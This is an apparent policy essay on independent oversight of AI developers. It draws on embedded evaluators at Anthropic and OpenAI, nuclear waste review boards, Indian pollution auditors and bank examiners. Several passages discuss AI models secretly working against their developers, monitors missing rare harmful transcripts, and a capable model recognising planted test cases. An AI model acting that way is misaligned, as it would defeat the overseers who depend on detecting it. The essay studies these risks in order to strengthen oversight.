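Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been METR's main technical contact.

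Korbak wrote that a manager told him he was losing his job at OpenAI because of how he had communicated with METR. The manager gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," Korbak added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing its ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any of its intellectual property. All three researchers feared their dismissal would discourage colleagues from speaking up.

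OpenAI said instead that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that it had dismissed nobody for raising safety concerns. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), it also said it agreed with the recommendations in a letter the three had sent its safety leadership, and remained committed to outside evaluators. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, reports that the company also claimed the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside firm. He thought most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers.

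The public evidence isn't enough to tell who is right. OpenAI may have had a serious reason that it could not disclose without revealing more confidential material, and the researchers may have told METR only what their jobs required. An ombudsman with the necessary access could read the company's investigation file and question both sides in private.

Whatever the reason, the effect on other employees could be much the same. An engineer at OpenAI who knows something useful has seen METR's main contact lose his job, and doesn't know exactly what the contact did wrong. Reviewers will learn little from staff who are afraid to talk. A developer that wants outside review to work should therefore tell employees in advance, in writing, what they may share with reviewers.

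### Anthropic's resident evaluators

Anthropic moved towards this on 15 October, when it announced that six METR employees had office space, company computers and roughly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessors. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes the company's statement that its staff can share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. The team does not have access to customer data, details of the models' architecture or legally privileged material.

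The last exception is reasonable, but if the company in the invented case asked its lawyers to write the estimate of long-term danger as legal advice, the evaluators might never see it.

Anthropic is cautious about sharing details of its architecture because evaluators may also work with its competitors. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. METR's team of six works separately from the rest of METR, and even METR researchers on other Anthropic projects cannot see its work. This protects Anthropic's secrets but prevents the team from asking some of its best-informed colleagues for help.

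METR can publish its findings about risks, incidents and the company's practices, and Anthropic has no veto. The company can require cuts that fall into narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR can publicly dispute a cut as long as it doesn't reveal what was there. Only METR has this arrangement. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes two lower tiers of access:

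- **First tier.** Evaluators study a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier, and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report.
- **Second tier.** Evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to cuts that they can dispute in public.

The final terms could have been worse. Reuters had reported days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, and a source said Anthropic had become more open as the talks went on.

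METR's separate 11-week study shows why the right to publish matters. Under its terms, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. According to Mowshowitz, that included the analysis of what might slow progress. METR accepts that the public therefore has to trust its judgement more than is ideal. A public overseer could read the full version and confirm whether the missing evidence supports the conclusion.

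Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking, where regulators post examiners permanently inside the largest banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. Jacob Krell, a security specialist at Suzu Labs quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, objected that big banks get whole teams of rotating examiners with decades of established procedure. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said, and he expected them to spend most of their capacity just keeping up with the paperwork.

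He is probably right if the aim is to check everything. It may be enough for one long-term question, such as how much of the research humans still direct, if the team can set its own priorities and doesn't have to respond to every new model.

### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that outside evaluators would get access similar to that of employees. On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations, each with a different task. OpenAI presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord.

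Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions. It will test four claims, quoted in full in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) and paraphrased here: training did not encourage models to subvert their developers, hard testing does not bring out such behaviour, models have not tried it during internal use, and OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

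These are good questions for long-term risk, but they concern OpenAI's current models. Apollo's access also covers only the models and periods the two have agreed on.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can choose its own priorities within that run. A second METR assessment, on monitoring, was only preliminarily agreed. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models as they train. Goodfire's role is closer to consulting than oversight. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the "primary audience" for its work is OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some results.

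OpenAI's rules on contact with staff are much stricter than Anthropic's. Apollo can talk to employees whom OpenAI has approved, and can suggest others. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. An employee therefore could not report a problem to Apollo without the company's knowledge.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but cannot request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its argument. Apollo needs either independent proof of anything it learned in conversation with staff or an attestation, a formal statement from OpenAI confirming it. If OpenAI refuses to provide an attestation, Apollo can say so.

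Suppose the invented company used the same rules, and an approved engineer told a reviewer that nobody had opened the weekly summary since June. The reviewer could not publish this on the engineer's word alone, and would need either the company's attestation or a log of who had opened the file. If there was no log and the company declined to attest, the report could state only that the company had refused to confirm something. These rules protect the company from false rumours, but they also make evidence hardest to publish where nobody kept a record.

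Critics focused on the gap between the agreements and Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. She thought conversations with staff mattered because "they tell you what you're missing".

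Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, objected that the company in many cases approves each member of the outside teams. It also noted that OpenAI concedes, in a footnote to its announcement, that METR's assessment will be less extensive than METR had proposed in October. Mowshowitz welcomed the voluntary agreements and thought the four organisations were good choices. But he concluded that the terms did not meet the September commitment, and worried that OpenAI was retreating from it.

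OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving assessors deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

Access to training data and unfinished versions of models is more than most outside evaluators have ever had, and OpenAI's caution about trade secrets is understandable when evaluators also work with its rivals. But Altman promised access like an employee's, and few employees need permission to talk to their colleagues. The restrictions also matter more for long-term risk than for most other questions. A test can show whether a model deceives people today, but the first sign that humans are slowly losing control over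 research might be an employee's complaint on Slack.

### The nuclear inspector down the corridor

American nuclear power stations have had resident inspectors since the late 1970s, and the programme expanded after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. The inspectors work for the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and have offices at the plant. Charnock and colleagues cite the federal rule on inspectors' access as a precedent for AI. It requires operators to give inspectors the same immediate access as regular employees, subject to the usual security and safety checks, and forbids plant staff from announcing an inspector's arrival.

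Charnock and colleagues set out seven questions that any embedded assessment has to answer. Six of them appear in this table.

| Question | Hugging Face investigation | METR at Anthropic since October | Apollo at OpenAI | Nuclear inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What do they examine? | Agents' behaviour around one incident | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Four claims about subversion | Safety across the plant |
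| How do they get information? | Transcripts, messages, answers from staff | Internal tools and open conversation with staff | Code, data, model versions, approved staff | Records, staff and the plant itself |
| How long do they stay? | Six days | Ongoing | Four months | Permanently, with staff who rotate |
| When do they come? | After the incident | Continuously | For one agreed pilot | Every working day, sometimes at night |
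| On what terms? | OpenAI's invitation | A voluntary agreement | A voluntary agreement | Federal rules |
| What can they publish? | What OpenAI did not redact | Findings without a veto, with narrow cuts | Two reports, with cuts and attestation | Regular public inspection reports |

Their seventh question is who hears about a serious concern. A nuclear inspector can take it to a regulator with the power to shut the plant, but none of the AI evaluators can turn to a regulator with comparable power.

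Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes closest to nuclear inspection in daily access and length of stay. The main difference is that a power station is legally required to let inspectors in, while Anthropic could end the agreement and would lose mainly its reputation for openness.

Permanent inspectors can still miss slow damage. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole almost through the reactor's steel lid. The damage had grown for years while resident inspectors worked at the site, and regulators had seen signs of acid deposits without recognising what they meant. People get used to what they see every day, and the same could happen to evaluators who watch researchers approve slightly less of the models' work each month.

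Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with a detailed public report at least every quarter and a stated reason whenever a developer refuses a request for information. At a minimum, they want reviewers to examine alignment and how internal agents are monitored and restricted. Alignment here includes whether today's methods for controlling models are likely to work on more capable ones, which is the listed topic closest to a long-term question.

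An overseer of long-term risk would also need to see the managers' own papers, including drafts of the risk estimate. The Hugging Face investigators and Apollo both received assignments about models rather than about the people who decide what to do with them. The overseer would also need a repeatable measurement. Each quarter, reviewers could pick ten recent experiments at random and ask the company's researchers to explain, without help from a model, why each one was worth running and what it had found. If the researchers could explain nine in March and four in December, the reviewers would have evidence that people were coming to understand less of the research, even if every document was in order.

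## Expertise for judging claims about the distant future

If the hypothetical company's researchers could explain fewer of their experiments each quarter, reviewers would know that people were losing track of the work. They wouldn't know how that would affect people in 2060, but they would have to reach a verdict before then. Nuclear waste reviewers have the most practice judging such distant effects, because some of the waste stays dangerous for hundreds of thousands of years.

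### How to argue about the next million years

For decades the US government planned to bury spent reactor fuel under Yucca Mountain, a ridge in the Nevada desert. An independent federal board reviewed the Department of Energy's science. The U.S. Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board's *Report to The U.S. Congress and The Secretary of Energy*, which covers 2006 and 2007, endorses the department's effort to back up its computer model with a safety case, the same kind of structured argument that some AI developers now write. Engineers build one roughly as follows:

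1. They list everything that could affect the waste, such as rain, earthquakes and somebody drilling a well, and drop whatever is too unlikely or too harmless to matter.
2. They combine the rest into scenarios.
3. They model each step by which waste could reach a person. At Yucca Mountain, rain would soak into the ground, drip onto metal containers, corrode them, dissolve some of the waste and carry it into groundwater that people drink.
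4. They run the model many times with different values for the uncertain quantities, and compare the resulting radiation doses with a legal limit.
5. They look for natural analogues, places where something similar has already happened. At Oklo in Gabon, uranium deposits worked as natural reactors about two billion years ago, and several of the by-products have moved only a few metres since.

Reviewers can check many of the steps that lead to the final dose, even though nobody can check the dose itself. For example, the Department of Energy had estimates from Sandia National Laboratories and the US Geological Survey of how much rain soaks into the mountain, and Sandia's were about three times as high. The board compared both with temperatures and salt concentrations measured deep inside the mountain, and the Geological Survey's fitted better. But Sandia had done more to account for uncertainty,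 so the board wanted the department to combine the strengths of the two.

The department instead kept Sandia's estimates and adjusted them statistically towards the low end. The board refused to endorse the adjustment because it had no strong technical basis. The board had found a weakness in a prediction about the distant future by examining salt that could already be measured.

Reviewers also need to check what the engineers left out in step 1. The department had left out corrosion that occurs when salty dust on a hot container draws moisture from the air. After an intensive review that included a two-day workshop, the board named two conditions that the department had to show were met to justify the omission. Reviewers likewise need to check what an AI developer has left off its list of harms.

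### A board that can read drafts but not give orders

Congress created the board in December 1987 through *Public Law 100-203*. Under the law, the National Academy of Sciences nominates at least two people for each vacancy and the president chooses one. Nominees must be eminent in science or engineering and cannot work for the Department of Energy, its contracted laboratories or its waste contractors. The 11 members serve part-time for four-year terms, with no more than ten professional staff.

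The board can take testimony under oath, and the department and its contractors must supply the records it asks for, including drafts and work in progress. An AI overseer would need this access too. The board must report to Congress and the energy secretary at least twice a year, but it cannot make the department act on its reports.

Even so, the board's advice helped change how the department explored the mountain. In the early and mid-1990s, when the department was considering blasting its way in, the board recommended horizontal tunnels instead of vertical shafts, and boring machines instead of explosives. It also asked for a side tunnel, the "cross-drift", through the rock where the waste would go. Knopman (2002), in *Assessing the Review Process*, credits these recommendations with contributing to important changes.

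Knopman sat on the board, so she was hardly a neutral judge, and the department might have chosen tunnel-boring machines anyway. But the side tunnel does exist, and Fulcher, Eastlund and Copeland (1999) describe in *Construction of the East-West Cross Drift Tunnel at the Yucca Mountain Site* how a rebuilt boring machine dug 2,681 metres of it after workers finished the main tunnel in 1997.

The board was less successful with chlorine-36, a radioactive isotope that nuclear weapons tests spread through the atmosphere. Scientists at Los Alamos found unusually high levels near faults in the tunnels, which suggested that water had travelled up to 300 metres down in less than 50 years (Roback, Jones and colleagues, 2002, *Effects of Sample Processing on Chlorine-36/Chlorine Ratios in Unsaturated Crystalline Rocks*). Water moving that fast would be a problem for a repository. But a second national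 laboratory and the Geological Survey looked for the same signal and didn't find it.

For seven years the board urged the department to find out who was right. The department eventually told the board that it had given up, and in June 2008 it applied for a licence without resolving the question. The board could only repeat that an answer would greatly increase confidence in the understanding of how water moves through the mountain.

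Both disputes were about collecting better evidence. The department needed tunnels to study the site anyway, but more work on chlorine-36 could have delayed the department and produced an unwelcome answer. A company preparing to release a model would have similar reasons to leave a question open, so an AI overseer should have a budget to commission a disputed test itself.

A small expert panel can also lose its expertise quickly. In January 2025 the White House asked the board's members to resign, and one of them told Nuclear Newswire that they had refused (*Independent nuclear waste board members asked to resign*). In July the administration dismissed seven of the remaining eight. Exchange Monitor's *Review board cut down to 1 member* (2025) reported that only the chair, Peter Swift, was left, although the staff and funding stayed in place. The board was still meeting in June 2026, according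 to Exchange Monitor (2026). Permanent staff can preserve the files and remember past arguments, but one member can't cover hydrology, corrosion and risk analysis alone.

### Why a court rejected a limit of 10,000 years

The board's job was to judge the science, while the Environmental Protection Agency set the radiation limit and decided how long it would apply. For the first 10,000 years, the agency's 2001 standard limited the dose to 15 millirem a year, roughly a twentieth of what an average American receives from natural sources. According to the Congressional Research Service's *EPA's Final Health and Safety Standard for Yucca Mountain*, the department also had to project doses beyond 10,000 years, up to their peak, but no limit applied to those later doses.

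Congress had told the agency to base its standard on the findings of the National Academy of Sciences. The academy had found no scientific basis for ending the standard at 10,000 years. It thought the site's geology was predictable for around a million years. It also thought the highest doses might come tens or hundreds of thousands of years from now, so the agency's limit could have expired before then.

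In July 2004 the D.C. Circuit (2004), a federal appeals court, struck down the cut-off because it was not "based upon and consistent with" the academy's findings. The other challenges to the agency's rule failed, as did a challenge to how Congress had chosen the site. Physics Today's *Court Rules Against 10 000-Year Radiation Safety Standard at Yucca Mountain* (2004) reported that everyone involved claimed victory within hours.

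The Environmental Protection Agency (2008) then amended the standard, keeping the limit of 15 millirem for the first 10,000 years and adding a limit of 100 millirem from then until a million years. People living in the year 20,000 could therefore legally receive almost seven times the dose allowed for people in the year 5000. The agency's main reason was that projections become less certain, which is a better reason than distance in time alone. Later people still get less protection, but the limits are explicit numbers that anyone can read and object to.

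The court ruled that the agency had ignored the advice of a scientific adviser named by Congress, not that 10,000 years was too short. Legislators who want an AI law to cover the distant future could similarly tie the assessment period to the published findings of an independent academy. Without such a requirement, a court would probably defer to whatever period the agency picked.

Regulators never issued a licence under the Yucca Mountain standard, because the project collapsed after years of political opposition. In March 2025 the Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board (NWTRB) was still urging the government to act on a repository, according to Nuclear Newswire's *NWTRB asks DOE, Congress to take action on geologic repository* (2025).

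### Sweden's argument about copper

Sweden has got further, despite a long dispute about whether its containers will last. It plans to put 12,000 tonnes of spent fuel in 6,000 copper canisters, 500 metres down in the bedrock at Forsmark, according to the Government of Sweden's *Final disposal of spent nuclear fuel* (2022). Each canister has a cast-iron insert and will sit in clay. Copper should last very long there because deep groundwater contains almost no oxygen, but researchers at KTH, a technical university in Stockholm, reported that copper corrodes even without oxygen.

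Strömberg, Calota and colleagues, who reviewed the plan for the Swedish radiation regulator, list this among the most debated ways a canister might fail, along with sulphide attack and the effects of gamma radiation. In 2018 an environmental court told the government that the uncertainties about the canisters were too great to approve the plan as it stood. SKB, the company responsible for the waste, submitted more evidence the following year.

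The government's two expert advisers drew different conclusions from it. The regulator became more confident that the repository could be safe. The Swedish National Council for Nuclear Waste, a scientific committee that only gives advice, warned that problems with the copper and the iron insert might show that the concept does not work. This is the summary given by Swahn (2022), whose group, MKG, opposed the licence. The council also argued in its own *Nuclear Waste State-of-the-Art Report 2022* (2022) that the canister needed more research.

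In January 2022 the government sided with the regulator and granted the licence. MKG complained in *The Swedish government disregards the opinion of the Environmental Court* that the government had not taken the council's warning seriously. But the regulator must still approve an updated safety analysis before construction, trial operation, regular operation, decommissioning and closure, according to the Swedish National Council for Nuclear Waste's *The licensing process*. The council made its own proposals for these steps and for a pilot phase, though the regulator would probably have worked in stages anyway.

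Some of the evidence comes from copper that SKB buried in hot clay underground for about twenty years. According to the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *Final repository for radioactive waste and spent nuclear fuel*, the latest results fit conventional theories of how copper corrodes. Even if the critics are wrong about copper, they could still have been useful, because a government with only one adviser might not have known how much there was to check.

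A law on automated AI research could use the same staged approach. The hypothetical company would need new approval at each stage, first before its models chose experiments, then before they ran them unsupervised, and finally before they trained a successor.

### How well the comparison holds

A reviewer can spend seven years on a question about the rock at Yucca Mountain and lose little, because the rock is nearly 13 million years old and will barely change in that time. But Anthropic finished training three new models in about three months in 2026, so a seven-year review of an AI system would end long after people had stopped using it.

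Copper also corrodes the same way whatever people think about it. The effects of the invented company's plan, however, depend on whether managers keep researchers who can work without the models, whether rivals do the same, and whether a legislature steps in. A forecast can change those choices. If a commissioner warned that people would lose control by 2040 and the company reversed its plan, the forecast would turn out wrong because the company had acted on it.

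Nuclear reviewers also have to account for human choices, since somebody might one day drill into the waste. The Yucca Mountain rule fixed the assumptions about these choices in advance. It specified a person who lives much as people in the nearby valley do now and drinks two litres of local well water a day, as well as the drilling accident that the Department of Energy had to analyse. An AI law could likewise require every developer to assume that its rivals will copy its practices, which would make assessments easier to compare. But people's behaviour is most of what an AI reviewer wants to know about, whereas it is only one part of the waste problem.

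People's record at long-range forecasting inspires little confidence. The psychologist Philip Tetlock scored about 28,000 predictions by political and economic experts and found that their accuracy fell towards chance about five years ahead. Slow-moving subjects may be easier to forecast. In a later study, Tetlock and colleagues found that specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons over periods of up to 25 years, but not at predicting changes to national borders over the same periods. A developer's claim that the chance of disaster by 2060 is 0.3% therefore deserves very little trust, as does a commissioner's claim that it is 3%.

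Reviewers can more easily test the short-term claims behind a long-term estimate than the estimate itself. If a company says its handover of research to AI models will stay reversible, reviewers can ask it to switch those models off for two weeks the following June and see whether its staff can still do research. If the staff can't design a decent experiment without the models, the claim is already false.

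In the 2000s the United States struggled to make Fogbank, a classified material it needed to refurbish nuclear warheads. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the responsible agency had kept few records from the 1980s and that nearly everyone who knew the process had left. The agency took years to relearn the process. An AI developer could lose its know-how in much the same way, though one case isn't enough to tell how likely that is.

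### Six kinds of skill

The invented handover raises questions that no single profession could answer.

| Skill | What its specialists would need to find out | Where to recruit them |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | Could a flaw in one model's aims pass to the next? | AI developers, evaluators, universities |
| Risk analysis | Which assumption drives the estimate, and do several lines of evidence share a flaw? | Nuclear power, aviation, insurance |
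| Forecasting | What would happen by next year if the long-term estimate were wrong? | Forecasting tournaments, intelligence agencies |
| Law | Must the company answer, and what can the body publish? | Regulators, ombudsmen's offices |
| Ethics | Who bears the risk, who benefits, and has a technical assumption already decided this? | Universities, medical ethics committees |
| Organisational inquiry | Who really made the decision, and did anyone feel unable to object? | Accident investigation, auditing |

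The U.S. Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board needed only some of these kinds of expertise. Its members must by law come from science and engineering, and it has listed specialists in nuclear risk, materials, hydrology and emergency management. It did not need philosophers because other public bodies had already set the radiation limit and the period over which it applied. By contrast, more than half the staff of Hungary's original commissioner for future generations were lawyers.

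An AI commission would probably need both halves, at least until a legislature sets a limit. Skill in investigating organisations is the easiest to overlook, because people tend to think of AI oversight as testing models. Someone who has investigated hospital deaths may be better than a programmer at working out why managers spent only twenty minutes discussing the distant future.

### Who governments can hire

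Machine-learning experts are the hardest to recruit, and Britain has made exceptions to several of its rules to employ them. Civil servants are normally hired through open competition. According to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute argued that it had to hire quickly and that the skills it needed "could not be found across government". The commission let it make a small number of appointments outside the usual process, within agreed limits. The institute added several rounds of technical and behavioural interviews to reduce the risk of hiring the wrong people.

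It also pays unusually well for a public body. Most of its technical offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000 a year. At the top of that range, the ordinary salary is £68,770, and a special technical allowance of £76,230 makes up more than half the total. For comparison, The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, advertised a two-year security engineering post in June 2026 at £45,505 to £51,465. Frontier developers can still pay their best researchers far more, often with shares in the company.

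These exceptions favour technical staff. The institute (AISI) can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas, but people in other roles have to meet the civil service's nationality rules. Some posts also need security clearance, which usually requires at least two years of recent residence in Britain, or ten for the highest level. An oversight body that copied this system could recruit an American programmer fairly easily but would have trouble hiring an American accident investigator.

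The European Commission's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, including engineers, lawyers, economists and policy specialists. It mostly has to hire citizens of EU countries, on EU pay scales. It can also consult a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts, who can formally alert it to serious risks from a model. Like the American waste board, the panel gives the office access to specialists who would not take a permanent government job, although part-time experts can't read a company's records every day.

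Evaluators don't have to follow civil service rules, but METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI have only six people each and mainly study models. A public commission might find it easier to add lawyers, ethicists and investigators to an existing technical team than to build a whole team itself.

### Using the company's AI to check the company

Small teams can have AI do much of the reading, as the outside investigators at OpenAI did, but the best tools often come from the companies under review.

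Such a tool may make mistakes, and reviewers who read a small sample of transcripts in full will mostly find the common ones. If the tool gets one transcript in ten badly wrong, reviewers who read thirty have a 96% chance of noticing at least one error. If it gets one in a hundred wrong, the chance falls to 26%, and they would need to read 299 to reach 95%. The rare errors may be the ones that matter, because a model planning something harmful wouldn't do so in every transcript.

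Reviewers could also write fake transcripts with a known problem, mix them in with the real ones and count how many the tool catches. This takes far less reading, though a capable model might recognise the fakes.

A model that reviewers use to check another model may have the same blind spots, especially if the same company trained both. Two tools that each miss one problem in ten would together miss only one in a hundred if their mistakes were unrelated, but still one in ten if they failed on the same cases. Using a rival company's model should help, though rivals train on much of the same material. If the reviewers run their model on the reviewed company's computers, the company might also see their questions and learn what they suspect. The reviewers could avoid this by running a weaker model on their own machines.

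Nuclear regulators had a similar problem, because many of the American experts on nuclear waste already worked for the Department of Energy. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission set up a separate research centre in Texas, which helped it build its own computer model of the waste repository to compare with the department's. A body overseeing AI developers can't train its own frontier model so cheaply, but it could keep at least one set of tools that no developer controls.

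For now, reviewers can rely on a company's AI to find problems much more than to rule them out. If the tool reports that nobody has opened the weekly summary since June, a person can check the log in a few minutes. If it reports no problems in a million pages, reviewers can't quickly check that report and should treat it as weak evidence.

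## Independence from the companies and from government

A reviewer with good tools may discover that nobody has opened the hypothetical company's weekly summary since June, but leave this out of the report. That is more likely if the company pays the reviewer, or if a minister who wants AI investment can dismiss them. Independence depends on at least five things: who appoints the overseer, who pays, who can end the appointment, who chooses what to review, and who edits the report. The table shows these for bodies described earlier.

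| Body | Who appoints? | Who pays? | Who can end it? | Who chooses the subject? | Who edits the report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear waste board | The president, from an academy's list | Congress | The president dismissed most members in 2025 | The board | The board |
| Canada's corporate ombudsperson | The government | The government | The government | The office | The office |
| Hungary's first commissioner for future generations | Parliament | Parliament | Two-thirds of Parliament | The commissioner, though complaints took up much of the time | The commissioner |
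| METR's team at Anthropic | Anthropic invited it | Donors; Anthropic supplies offices and computers | Anthropic | METR, within Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | METR, apart from narrow cuts |
| Hugging Face investigators at OpenAI | OpenAI invited them | Their own organisations; OpenAI gave computing credits | OpenAI | OpenAI set the limits | OpenAI could cut most non-public information |

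The waste board chose its own subjects and wrote its own reports for decades, but that didn't protect its members from dismissal. METR can publish criticism that Anthropic dislikes, but Anthropic could then decline to work with it again. An overseer whom nobody can dismiss may still achieve little if somebody else chooses its subjects. The invented company, for example, could have such an overseer spend a year studying whether its chatbot is polite to customers.

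### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence that independence changes what auditors report comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. From 1996, the state required plants with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured pollutants in the air and wastewater, and sent a report to the state regulator. The rules were strict on paper. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false readings could lose the right to work.

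But the plants chose and paid the auditors. The plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the area, cost roughly 40,000. At that price, many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They picked about half the plants at random and made four changes there over two years:

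1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges came back unannounced and measured 20% of the readings again, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
4. In the second year, the fund paid for accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the re-checks got 52,500 rupees per audit, the least accurate quarter got 35,000, and the rest got 40,000.

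The researchers also re-measured some plants that had stayed under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the legal limit for airborne particles, but the re-checks found that 59% exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just inside the limit, compared with 19% of the re-checks. The auditors seem to have invented readings that were low enough to pass but not so low that they would raise suspicion.

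Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limits. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time were more truthful under the new one, so the arrival of more honest people can't explain the result. False reporting didn't stop completely, though, since suspiciously many particle readings were still just inside the limit.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings normally vary). Nearly all of the reduction came from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed.

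The regulator's habits probably explain that pattern. It rarely cut off a plant's power or threatened to close it when a reading was slightly over the limit, but it did one or the other more than 70% of the time when a reading exceeded ten times the limit. Honest reports therefore mattered most to the plants furthest over the limit. An honest AI evaluator might have less effect on a developer if no regulator acts on its reports.

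The trial can't separate the effects of the four changes, because every plant in the new system got all of them. The sample was too small to test each one separately, and Duflo and colleagues doubt that some would have worked alone. Plants could still have shopped around for a lenient auditor if payment was central but auditors weren't assigned, and an assigned auditor could have accepted a side payment if there were no re-checks.

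The pollution that auditors reported in the new system had been falling through the first year, then jumped just as bonuses for accuracy began. That suggests the bonuses helped, but the researchers didn't introduce them at random, so something else that changed that season could also be responsible.

### What would carry over to AI

The new system cost about $1,300 more per plant, and the researchers tentatively estimated the benefit at $7,300. A similar system for AI developers would be cheap compared with what the companies spend. Re-checking would be much harder, though, because a second team can measure the same wastewater ten days later but can't measure the chance of losing control of AI by 2060.

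A second team could still re-check the facts behind that estimate. If an evaluator reported that the invented company's researchers approved every experiment their models ran in March, the second team could check fifty experiments from the log for approvals. It could also read the company's risk assessment without seeing the first team's review, and list the gaps it found. If the first team had missed six of them, whoever assigns the work would have a reason to ask why.

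Gujarat also had 42 audit firms available in the trial's first year, while only a handful of organisations can assess a frontier developer in depth. Random assignment among four evaluators would still stop a company from choosing the friendliest. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's books, and an AI evaluator would certainly need time to learn about a developer. In November, California's government said it would consider assigning verifiers to companies itself.

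### Rating agencies and the banks that paid them

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Investors once paid for the ratings, but since the 1970s the large agencies have mostly charged the companies that issue the debt. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled home loans into securities and paid the agencies to rate them.

The policy analyst Keller Scholl recounts in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that if someone at a credit rating agency doubted that a bundle of mortgages deserved AAA, the safest rating, the bank could take it to a more compliant competitor. Congress's inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis later found that 83% of the mortgage securities that the agency Moody's rated AAA in 2006 were eventually downgraded.

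Falling house prices also surprised many people who had no fees at stake, so the bad ratings alone don't prove that payment corrupted the agencies. Two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite provide stronger evidence that it did. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency appeared to have more business to lose.

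Griffin and Tang studied ratings of complex debt securities within a single credit rating agency. The staff who monitored ratings internally were more accurate than the more business-minded staff who issued them, and the gap between the two groups' assessments predicted later downgrades. A body overseeing AI developers could add a similar check at little cost. Before publishing an assessment, it could give the file to colleagues who have never met anyone from the company and see whether they reach the same conclusion.

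The rating agencies lost business immediately if they refused to give an inflated rating. Any penalty for giving one came years later and never threatened their survival. An evaluator who wrongly approves the hypothetical company's handover would have even less to fear, because they will probably have retired by 2060.

### Examiners who worked among the bankers

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York stations examiners inside the largest banks, and Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to this practice. The examiners deferred to the banks they supervised, even though the New York Fed had no clients to lose.

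After the 2008 financial crisis, the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, why its supervisors had missed so much. His 2009 report said that supervisors deferred too much to the banks and that staff were afraid to speak up. One person he interviewed said they had seen regulatory capture set in within three weeks of starting the job.

Carmen Segarra joined the New York Fed in 2011 and worked as an examiner at Goldman Sachs. She secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, which ProPublica and the radio programme This American Life made public in 2014. In one recording, a senior colleague called a Goldman deal "legal but shady", but the examiners questioned the bank gently when they met to discuss it.

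Segarra concluded that Goldman had no proper company-wide policy on conflicts of interest, and her superiors disagreed. The New York Fed dismissed her after seven months. She said it was for refusing to change her finding, while the Fed said it was for her performance. A court threw out her lawsuit on legal grounds without a trial, so nobody settled which account was right.

Bank examiners can become lenient without being bribed, because they need bankers to find and explain documents, and it is awkward to accuse people whose help they need. METR has admitted to leaving out some unflattering claims to protect its working relationships with companies, and that was before any of its staff had desks at Anthropic.

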